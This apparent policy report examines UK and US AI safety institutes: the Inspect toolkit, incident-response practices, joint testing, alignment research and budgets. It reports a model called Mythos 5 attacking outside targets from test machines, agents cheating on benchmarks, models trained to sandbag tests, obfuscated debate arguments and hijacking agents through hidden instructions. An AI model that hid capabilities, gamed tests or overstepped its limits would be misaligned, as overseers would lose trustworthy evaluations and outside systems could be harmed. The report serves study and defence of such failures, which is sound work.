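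If a company built the software and sold it for £110,000 a copy, a university team that would save only £20,000 by using it would go without, even though another copy costs almost nothing to make. A government institute needs the software for its own tests anyway, so sharing it adds only the cost of documentation and support.

Testers have too few shared tools, and too few people to maintain them, because each team tends to build its own. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes much of the necessary infrastructure as "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation". IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses, the programs that run a test and mark the answers. Researchers who built a shared database of results had to translate them from 31 formats. Scores on nominally identical tests often differ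 by as much as 20 percentage points.

### How Inspect works

AISI released its testing toolkit, Inspect, in May 2024. Inspect supplies the parts that most tests have in common, so testers only have to write what is new. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, said that collaboration on safety testing required "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*.

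Take an invented test of whether a customer service agent leaks a staff password. It has 20 cases, each with a customer's question and a folder of notes. One note in each folder contains both the answer and a password. UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation describes the parts such a test would need:

| Part | What it does | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Lists the inputs and what a good result looks like | 20 questions, each with the password that must not appear |
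| Solver | Sets the steps the model goes through | Gives the model its instructions and lets it work until it replies |
| Tools | Let the model act | A command for opening files |
| Sandbox | Isolates what the model does from other systems | An isolated machine that holds the fake notes |
| Scorer | Marks the result | Searches the reply for the password |
| Log | Records every step | Every instruction, file opened, reply and mark |

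To test a rival company's model, the tester changes the model's name in the command that starts the test. Everything else stays the same.

Suppose the scorer finds the password in 2 of the 20 replies, so the model appears to be safe 90% of the time. The tester then reads the log and finds that in five cases the model never opened the note, so it had no password to leak. In another case, it wrote the password with a space in the middle, which the scorer missed. The model therefore saw the password in 15 cases and kept it secret in 12, or 80%, which the tester could not have worked out from the final score alone.

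### Who uses it?

Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months. It said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its testing platform on top of Inspect, and CAISI used Inspect's agent software to assess GLM-5.2. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. UK AISI chose to highlight Apollo and METR, and gives no total number of users. Apollo's decision is still good evidence that Inspect is useful, because Apollo already had a working tool and was willing to do the work of switching.

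A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. AISI has also released tools for isolating models during tests, and Transect, which makes large tests of agents easier to understand. On 18 June 2026 it published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the other systems a testing organisation needs. The playbook has five parts:

- Evaluate covers Inspect and how to write tests that others can repeat.
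- Isolate explains how to match the containment to the danger of the test.
- Connect covers the link to developers' models, including records of use and control of costs.
- Run describes the computers, data and software that researchers work with.
- Scale explains how to run the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

About five weeks later, Mythos 5 began attacking outside targets from AISI's test machines, which staff had connected to the open internet. AISI had the tools to isolate the model and had just published advice on using them. Shared tools make careful testing easier, but someone still has to choose the right settings for each test.

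### What NIST and CAISI contribute

CAISI writes more guidance than software. Its draft AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, covers automated tests and how to make them valid, transparent and repeatable. AI 800-3 covers the statistics, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring after release, when users will try things that no tester thought of. AI 800-4 describes current practices and challenges, which NIST identified through workshops with practitioners and a review of published research.

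Much of CAISI's recent work concerns agents, which are harder to test than chatbots because they can cheat. For example, an agent told to break into a simulated server might find a published solution online, and its score would be a poor measure of its hacking ability. CAISI has published research on how agents cheat, according to a March presentation by NIST (2026). AISI's cyber tests have the same problem, so a shared method for detecting cheating would help every tester.

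CAISI also built an imitation of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and used it to test whether attackers could hijack an agent through hidden instructions. It released its improved test code for others to use. A newer CAISI system searches for new attacks by repeatedly altering the most successful ones. NIST warns that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. So although GLM-5.2 resisted all of the 31 publicly known attacks it was tested against, this is weak evidence that it would resist a new one.

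These projects are related to CAISI's agent standards initiative, which aims to make agents secure, able to work with other systems, and trusted enough for wide use. CAISI received about 400 responses when it asked for advice on agent security. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft set of common terms for attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. Testers need common terms because they cannot compare hijacking rates if they count different things as hijacking.

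### Rules for when a test goes wrong

On 16 October 2026, CAISI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Actions that result from an outsider hijacking the agent do not count. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident.

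The word "implicit" is important. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to leave outside targets alone in AISI's July test, but its attack would still count. Several of the practices also address weaknesses in that test:

| Recommended practice | AISI's July test |
|---|---|
| Limit network access, if possible to an approved list | Agents had open internet access |
| Tell agents the limits of their task | Nobody ruled out attacks on outside targets |
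| Limit communication between agents | Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left |
| Monitor for unexpected activity | General network security noticed the problem three days late |

Most of this is ordinary computer security applied to agents. The definitions may be more useful, because companies that define incidents the same way can combine their records and see whether the problem is growing. The practices also include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but both are voluntary. The agencies have not yet set a common scale for the severity of incidents and leave that to future work.

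### NIST's hidden tests

On 24 July 2026, NIST launched a testing platform called AITE, which is run by a division other than CAISI. An organisation with unpublished data can submit a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the data and publishes each named model's scores with measures of uncertainty. The data owner learns which models are good at its task without running the tests itself.

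The platform is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks (NIST, 2026). These tests use data on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so they are not safety tests. NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do as well on other tasks. But the same arrangement would suit a safety test, because NIST has no model of its own to promote and can keep the questions private.

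### Do different countries get the same result?

The international network of institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Members confirmed its new name and its narrower focus on the science of evaluation after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The UK is the network's coordinator for 2026.

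Network members have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same public tests to the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores, out of 100:

| Institute | School maths | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
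| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together to find out why the maths scores differed. They traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software picked out the final answer. A model can solve a problem correctly and still be marked wrong if the software cuts its answer short or picks out the wrong part of it.

The reading scores differed because the American team let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave only basic instructions. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. Someone who saw the scores of 73 and 83 without this explanation would probably assume they came from two different models.

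The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as the exercise's leaders. The third exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. The US is not listed as a participant in either exercise.

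The part on fraud and leaks used 158 tasks in nine languages. Some were openly harmful, some hid a malicious instruction in a file, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. Refusing an innocent task counted as a failure, so a model could not pass by refusing everything. Two other models marked the results, and people who knew each language then checked the marks. This is valuable work for a network because few institutes could find experts in Telugu, Kiswahili and Farsi on their own staff.

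The design has two weaknesses. The human checkers could see the models' marks, which may have made them more likely to agree with those marks. Singapore ran the main tests, while the other countries mostly checked the results in their own languages. The exercise could show whether people and models mark an agent the same way, but it was a weaker test of whether institutes working separately would get the same result.

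### Leaked questions and shared mistakes

Public tests can leak into training data. Nearly all of the 158 tasks in the third exercise came from public datasets, as do many of the tests in Inspect Evals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the ministry that houses Canada's institute, recommends publishing some questions and hiding others. If a model scores 80% on the public half and 65% on an equally difficult hidden half, it was probably trained on some of the public questions.

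ISED warns that a developer can use published test questions to generate similar ones for training, so testers would have to keep a large share of the questions private. Outsiders then can't check the private questions for mistakes. Institutes can partly solve this by sharing the questions with one another. The testing software can still be public, because testers can load a private dataset into Inspect.

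A shared tool may spread its mistakes to every institute that uses it. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original software in the first exercise, they might all have scored the model at about 90% on maths and taken their agreement as proof that the score was right. They found the mistake because they had set up the test differently. AISI and CAISI later both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6. Their agreement was good evidence that the choice of tasks hadn't skewed the result, but weaker evidence that the software hadn't, since CAISI used Inspect and AISI probably did too.

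A widely used tool may well also contain fewer mistakes, because many users can find ones that a single team would miss. A sensible compromise is to use Inspect for most tests and regularly repeat a few with another tool. The network already has a second platform, Singapore's Moonshot, and used both in its first exercise.

A shared tool may also lead testers to measure whatever it makes easy to measure. NAAIMES's guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that automatic marking favours abilities a machine can score. It recommends checking a sample of the marks against human judgement.

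### Are standards too slow?

The network's guide came out in July 2026, more than a year and a half after the first joint test. It covers automated tests of what models can do but leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and behaviour, which are the most urgent parts of the institutes' work. It also refers readers to AI 800-2, which was still a draft.

Some guidance arrives much faster. CAISI and the security agencies published their incident practices 80 days after AISI discovered the July attack. NIST took longer with its workshop on managing AI incidents, which it held on 14 May but did not report on until November (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST is also trying to speed up formal standards by writing "zero drafts", early versions that it will pass to standards bodies.

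Setting standards quickly also has risks. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage developers to game the tests or hold back better methods, and a fixed list of approved tests would be out of date within months. Institutes should therefore quickly publish advice that they can revise, and save formal standards for things that change slowly, such as definitions and what a report must disclose.

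### Why not leave it to companies and nonprofits?

Companies and nonprofits already build much of this. For example, AISI used Anthropic's Petri to test GPT-6 Astra. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, has a system that automatically collects test scores and records changes, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Inspect is now partly a private effort, since AISI develops it with Meridian Labs, a group founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. A London nonprofit, Generality Labs, maintains Inspect's collection of ready-made tests.

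Before writing a new tool, an institute should check whether a good one already exists and, if so, help improve it. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes AISI working this way with a coalition of outside researchers.

Public money is most useful for maintenance, which is less attractive to donors and companies than a new product. Volunteers can write a test in a weekend, but someone has to check it and keep it working as models change. Generality Labs now accepts code for *Inspect Evals* only from approved contributors and asks everyone else to report problems and send their logs.

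Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard tool for public bodies, nonprofits, testing firms and developers, and could make it much cheaper to start a testing firm. They think this would require sustained government support. If AISI stopped funding Inspect, users could take over the code because its licence is open. A government host for hidden tests would be harder to replace, because rival developers would have to agree on another host to trust with their models.

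## Should institutes do alignment research or only evaluate?

Evaluations test how a model behaves, while alignment researchers try to change that behaviour or find evidence that good behaviour will last. CAISI's mandate covers evaluation but not alignment research. AISI does both, and also funds outside alignment research through the Alignment Project. Some people want institutes to stick to independent testing, and others think they should mainly choose the problems and fund other researchers to solve them.

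### The case for evaluation only

CAISI is the clearest example of this approach. The 2025 statement that set out its tasks directs it to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Testers can show that a model writes attack code by getting it to write some, but they can't show in this way that a future model would deceive its supervisors. The wording therefore steers CAISI away from the problem that worries many alignment researchers most.

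One argument for only evaluating is that institutes have too few technical staff to do both. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to make CAISI's testing compulsory before release. Developers could still release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would work only if CAISI had enough people and tools to finish tests on time. Moving an engineer from testing to alignment research would weaken the rule by making missed deadlines more likely.

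Another argument against doing alignment research is that it could compromise an institute's neutrality. If AISI invented a training method, a developer adopted it, and AISI then tested the resulting model, a bad result would embarrass AISI as well as the developer. The US Congress dealt with a more serious conflict of this kind in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. AISI has less at stake because it doesn't sell or certify anything, but it already works closely with companies it tests, including Google DeepMind, with which it has a research agreement.

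NIST has shown that a government body can judge a method well without having designed it. In 1997 it invited cryptographers to propose a new encryption standard. It accepted 15 designs in 1998, and the cryptographers spent about two years looking for weaknesses in one another's work before NIST chose a design by two Belgians. That design is still the world's most widely used cipher. Alignment is harder to judge this way because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned, whereas cryptographers largely agree on what counts as breaking a cipher.

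A committee of British MPs also sees the government's role mainly as checking. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI, and a shortage of government alignment research is not among them. The ten include the lack of legal powers to access models, of independent verification of safety claims, and of a power to stop dangerous development.

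Few people seem to argue that institutes should, as a matter of principle, only evaluate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to act as an "honest broker", which sounds close to this position, but they also want it to rely less on pre-release testing and do more research on subjects such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

### The case for doing both

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has argued for doing both alignment research and evaluation since at least 2025. In *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, it wrote that models were improving much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. An institute that only evaluated models could measure this gap but would do nothing to close it.

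AISI has separate teams for safeguards, control and alignment. Control means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm, for example by having a second model monitor it and a person check anything suspicious. AISI expects control to become unreliable once models are too capable for human checkers to follow. At that point, people would need models that don't try to cause harm, which is the aim of alignment research.

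Testers also need alignment theory to know what their results mean. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. It has about a 90% chance of passing a 1,000-task test without an incident, but if people then give it a million tasks a day, it will cause about 100 incidents a day. Running more tasks in the test would help, unless the model recognises tests and behaves well in them. In that case, testers would need to know something about how training shapes a model's motives, or be able to examine its internal workings.

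The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that deep research is also important for attracting the best people. It proposes a new federally funded laboratory for both long-term research and quick evaluations. CAISI would coordinate standards and oversee the laboratory, whose research would also cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control. President Trump's AI Action Plan already gives the Commerce Department the job of promoting such research, though it is not on CAISI's own list of tasks. The proposal would keep both testing and research at some distance from the office that sets policy. The main drawback is time, since recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to set up.

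A 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found that the first institutes focused on evaluations and did research to support them. It also noted the criticism that institutes specialised too narrowly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded the same year that evaluations alone can't establish that a model is safe. But it mainly wanted stronger regulation to make up for this, so doubts about evaluations don't necessarily lead to support for alignment research.

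### What AISI's alignment researchers do

The alignment team's first goal is honesty, because a dishonest model could hide its other faults and because people could use an honest model to help with the rest of alignment research. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that honesty isn't sufficient, since an honest AI doing research could still be wrong.

Much of the team's work starts with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. AISI's control researchers have sketched one for a company that wants to let an AI agent work on its internal systems without leaking sensitive information. It depends on three claims:

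1. The testers who tried to make the agent leak information drew out its full ability.
2. The protections work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
3. The company makes cautious assumptions when it uses the test results to estimate the risk in real use.

If any of these claims is false, the argument fails. By writing the argument out, researchers can see which claim has the least evidence and so what to study next.

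AISI used the same approach to define a problem it calls "eliciting bad contexts", which means finding the situations that would cause a model to behave maliciously. Researchers may be able to do this by examining the model's internal workings without understanding all of them. If they succeed, others can rely on the result when they design training methods.

### Training models to argue before a judge

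The team's best-known work is on debate. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who later became AISI's chief scientist, and two colleagues proposed having two models argue for different answers to a question. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the model that won. The judge might be unable to answer the question alone, but should find it easier to recognise a mistake once a model has pointed it out. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, this training will teach models to argue honestly.

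A dishonest model could get around this with a very long argument. Suppose it gives 100 steps in support of a false conclusion, and neither model knows which step is wrong. The honest model can tell the judge that there is a mistake but not where it is, so the dishonest model wins. According to the AI Security Institute, a dishonest model can produce such an argument fairly quickly, while an honest one might need exponentially more time to refute it.

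Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, assigns each step a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate then moves to that step. This repeats until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

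In the example above, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the judge should not accept the conclusion. The dishonest prover can't show that any estimate is wrong, because it can't locate the mistake either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest model can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

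The most important assumption is that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The 100-step argument violates this assumption, because raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance that the whole argument is correct from 37% to 90%, and a model probably can't estimate that precisely. A prover with a long but correct argument might therefore fail to convince the judge. This would make the method less useful, but it would still give models no incentive to lie.

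The result is a mathematical proof that applies only once training has reached a point where neither model could do better by changing its strategy. Real training may never get there, for example because the models never try some of the strategies they need to learn. AISI's agenda lists other unsolved problems, including judges who make the same mistake repeatedly. A model that is honest on average could still give an occasional dishonest answer, which might be enough to cause a disaster.

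This theoretical work is valuable, but none of it required legal powers or secret information. Any organisation willing to employ the same people could have produced it. Irving worked on debate at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI, and has since left for the nonprofit Resolution.

### Can testers catch a model that underperforms on purpose?

AISI's research on deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is much more closely connected to government testing. If a model hid a dangerous capability, every institute that tested it might wrongly conclude that the capability was absent.

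*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues at AISI, tested whether researchers could detect models trained to underperform. One group prepared several models and trained some of them to underperform in certain conditions. Another group could not reliably identify which ones. Studying the models' answers was not enough, because a model can convincingly imitate a weaker one. Examining their internal activity was more promising but still unreliable.

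The most useful technique was to give a model a little extra training on the task, which consistently brought out the hidden abilities of models that were deliberately underperforming. But it also improved some normal models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Testers can still use extra training to get a more accurate score, even if they can't tell whether a model was underperforming on purpose.

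These results come from models that people had trained to underperform. A model that learned to underperform on its own might be easier or harder to catch, and today's models are much more capable than those of 2025. Still, the study gives institutes a practical reason to ask developers to let them train a model further during a test, which an institute without alignment researchers might not know to request.

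### The November 2026 letter

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks from AI. The government published the letter the next day, when Burnham read part of it to a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, the directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that they saw "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

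They were concerned partly because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and partly because of AISI's own test results. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI put the doubling time at under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Shortening the doubling time from eight months to five raises a year's growth from nearly threefold to more than fivefold.

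The letter is a strong argument for more alignment research. If the techniques are inadequate, more testing will confirm the problem without solving it. The letter is also hard to reconcile with a mandate limited to demonstrable risks, because the directors were warning about systems that don't exist yet. But it doesn't establish who should do the research. AISI could do it, pay others to do it, or persuade developers to spend more on it.

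The government's response was mostly about testing and standards. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) offers AI companies independent evaluation by AISI and promises that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. A government institute is well placed to provide both, but they will be less useful than they sound if AISI is right that nobody has methods good enough to put in a standard.

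The letter also shows that a government evaluator can get its findings to legislators quickly. The prime minister read the warning to MPs the next day, which would have been unlikely if a university team had published it.

### The case for setting problems and funding others

An institute that does little alignment research of its own could still respond to the letter's warning by describing the unsolved problems clearly enough for outsiders to work on them and funding the best proposals. AISI already does much of this through the Alignment Project.

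Paying for outside research could help with the neutrality problem, because outsiders would design the methods and the institute would judge them. OpenAI and Irving have expressed doubts about relying on companies' own teams. Those doubts are another reason to fund outside research, which the government can do without employing the researchers.

But an institute needs alignment expertise to set good problems. One example is the long-argument problem in debate, where a dishonest model could win by making its argument too long to check. It took researchers who had worked on the theory to see this problem and turn it into a precise question that a mathematician could work on. Someone who had only read about debate might have funded experiments on whether it helps human judges instead.

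An institute also needs experts to recognise a good answer. Without them, it would have to rely on outside reviewers, many of whom work for developers or hope for a grant themselves. A few people might be enough to do this job well, but they would have to be good researchers, and good researchers rarely want to spend all their time reading other people's proposals. To keep them, the institute may have to let them do some research of their own.

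### What happens when AI does the research?

AI agents can already do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested them on ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Chen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

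Five agents worked on each problem at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program tested the result on several benchmarks and added the score to a shared leaderboard. The agents could see what the others had tried, and had up to 48 hours to find a better method.

The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on only one benchmark. On each benchmark, the program measured how much the method closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score. It combined these figures with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53%, but a geometric mean of zero. The program also rejected methods that damaged the model's general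 abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The best ones also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also worked on seven of the problems, each with up to eight hours to propose a method for one of them. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 in model use, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

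Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair to the humans. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly luck. But even if a human with more time could match the agents, an institute would have little reason to employ people to search for such methods by hand.

People still had to decide what to measure. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. The agents also cheated in about 38 (2.4%) of the 1,601 runs the researchers monitored. Some resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a step that broke the rules.

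Independent tests become more valuable when developers use agents to improve a model's scores. A developer whose agents have spent a week doing this needs a test that the agents could not have seen or imitated. An institute could keep such tests secret and use them on models from every developer. It would need several tests for each problem and would have to replace them as details leaked.

Agents seem much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton measured this in *TASTE* (August 2026) by having models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with expert ratings 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The margin of error with so few pairs is about 10 points, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026.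 Two scored close to 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in four areas of computing research. It compared more than 90,000 proposals written by AI agents with the papers human researchers later published. The agents were better at finding subjects people would work on than at turning those subjects into concrete approaches.

This weakness may not last. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that researchers trained a model to make better choices partway through long tasks, and that the model's advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. But they could see which choices had led to success and train on those. Alignment proposals rarely have such clear outcomes, and it may take years to find out whether one was right.

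For now, automation strengthens the case for evaluation and for choosing problems, and weakens the case for institute staff inventing fixes to problems that benchmarks already measure. It weakens the case less for research on topics like debate and deliberate underperformance, where no benchmark can show whether an agent's research has succeeded. In 2025 the AI Security Institute expected automation to work for some parts of alignment and fail for others. An agent could also do harm on the harder parts, because the people checking its work might miss a convincing mistake.

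### What can a government team do that others can't?

The table compares some kinds of alignment work that an institute might take on.

| Work | What a government team adds | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods for problems that benchmarks measure | Very little | Developers, universities and AI agents |
| Theory, such as the work on debate | Steady funding | Universities, developers and nonprofits such as Resolution |
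| Detecting deliberate underperformance | Access to several developers' unreleased models | Outside testers with private agreements |
| Checking a developer's safety case | Independence, and secret knowledge if the case concerns weapons | Outside reviewers, if the developer agrees |
| Secret tests for models that AI agents have improved | A host that rival developers might all trust | Nonprofits, with more difficulty |

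An institute can add the most in the last three rows, which are all forms of evaluation. People who think institutes should only evaluate are therefore largely right about where a government has an advantage. But evaluation also requires people who understand alignment. Someone who has never written a safety case will struggle to find the weak claim in a developer's safety case. The study of deliberate underperformance was also alignment research, and it produced better advice for testers.

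AISI's policy of doing both is therefore easier to defend for research that improves its tests than for theory. AISI had a good reason to start working on theory when few other organisations were paying for it. Now that Resolution is well funded and has some of the same researchers, AISI should probably do less theory itself but keep enough expertise to judge what others produce.

Outside funding for theory could also fall. Resolution depends heavily on one charitable funder, and companies can cut safety research when they need the staff for a product. If outside funding collapsed, theory would again pass the test of being work that no one else would pay for, and an institute that had kept a few good theorists could expand much faster than one starting from nothing.

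AISI will sometimes design a method that developers want to use, and it should not then be the only judge of whether the method works. It could ask another country's institute to test the method, and it could publish enough detail for universities to try to break it.

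## Do institutes have the people, money and computing power?

An institute that tests models, judges alignment research and maintains shared software needs specialists whom AI developers also want to hire. AISI has enough money and staff to do some of each. CAISI has less than a fifth of AISI's budget and has duties that AISI does not.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £60 million planned for 2026/27 (about $80 million), before an October 2026 increase | About $15 million in the year to September 2026 |
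| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Usual top salary for technical staff | £145,000 (about $195,000) | About $195,000 at 2025 rates, with higher pay for some senior posts |
| Computing power | Priority access to national supercomputers | Mostly rented cloud servers |

The conversions use the October exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which put £120 million at $161 million.

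### How much money does each institute have?

Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times as much funding as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. AISI therefore has up to twice as much money per employee, though it spends some of that on grants to outsiders.

DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million on AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough "to maintain current operations". At 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices. The four years total £240 million, the amount that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported for AISI. DSIT treats these figures as a guide because it can move money between years and programmes.

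The government then added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the money on 24 October, and the Budget four days later included it, according to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*. Neither gives the period it covers, which makes a large difference to what AISI can do each year:

| Period | Extra money a year | AISI's total a year |
|---|---|---|
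| One year | £120 million | £180 million |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million |

The £120 million is probably a total for several years, because the Treasury gave an annual figure for another programme in the same announcement but not for this one. Three years seems most likely, since DSIT's existing plan ends in 2029/30. If so, AISI's budget would rise by two thirds, to about nine times CAISI's.

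Some of the new money may go on competing for staff. The same Budget gives £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect AI agents operating outside their intended controls and respond to them. Another £70 million will set up a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both will need people who understand AI agents and cybersecurity, and AISI is an obvious place to recruit them from.

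CAISI's funding is both smaller and less secure. In an April letter to congressional budget leaders, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations noted that Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI work, including $10 million for CAISI. The other $5 million of CAISI's annual budget comes from a federal technology modernisation fund, as part of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The second year ended in September 2026.

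For the year that began in October, the president asked Congress for $27 million: $11 million for existing work and $16 million for faster testing and more evaluations of Chinese models. Transformer reported that one bill in Congress would authorise $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed, while a draft of another would authorise $100 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who helped draft the larger proposal, thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law.

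### How much does CAISI need?

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had given CAISI, then estimated how many people each would take. It concluded that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a limited role and $84 million for its full one.

With $26 million, CAISI could run its core tests on new American and foreign models for weapons, cyber and foreign influence risks, and write basic standards. It would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. With $84 million, it could run more tests more often, help intelligence agencies decide what to look for in foreign AI projects, and help set up a centre where companies share reports of AI-enabled attacks.

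IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for everyone and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs, giving about $350,000 per person. The table breaks down the full estimate. IFP published the first four figures and the percentages, and the amount for leadership and support staff is the remainder.

| Item | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
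| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | 13.7 |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Leadership and support staff | 12.7 |
| Other overheads (10% of staff costs) | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants (10% of staff costs and overheads) | 7.1 |
| Computing power (8% of staff costs and overheads) | 5.7 |
| Total | 84.0 |

At $350,000 per person, this would pay for about 185 people, and the limited version would pay for about 57. If CAISI spent its current $15 million in the same proportions, it could employ about 33.

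IFP says it allowed for one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, but the $12.7 million for support staff would pay for one for every four. Using IFP's stated ratio, the total would be between $74 million and $79 million. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many technical staff CAISI needs. IFP's technical staffing numbers are informed guesses, based on conversations with evaluation organisations and the size of bodies such as AISI. IFP also acknowledges that research on hidden backdoors could make good use of many more people.

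The total depends heavily on the assumed average salary of $195,200, because every other cost in the model is a percentage of staff costs. IFP acknowledges that this salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. If the average were $300,000, the same team would cost about $129 million.

Computing power is probably the weakest part of the estimate. IFP budgets it at 8% of staff costs and overheads, but an institute's needs depend on how many models it tests and how long each test runs. An agent that works on a task for days can use far more computing power than a chatbot answering questions, even if the same staff run both tests.

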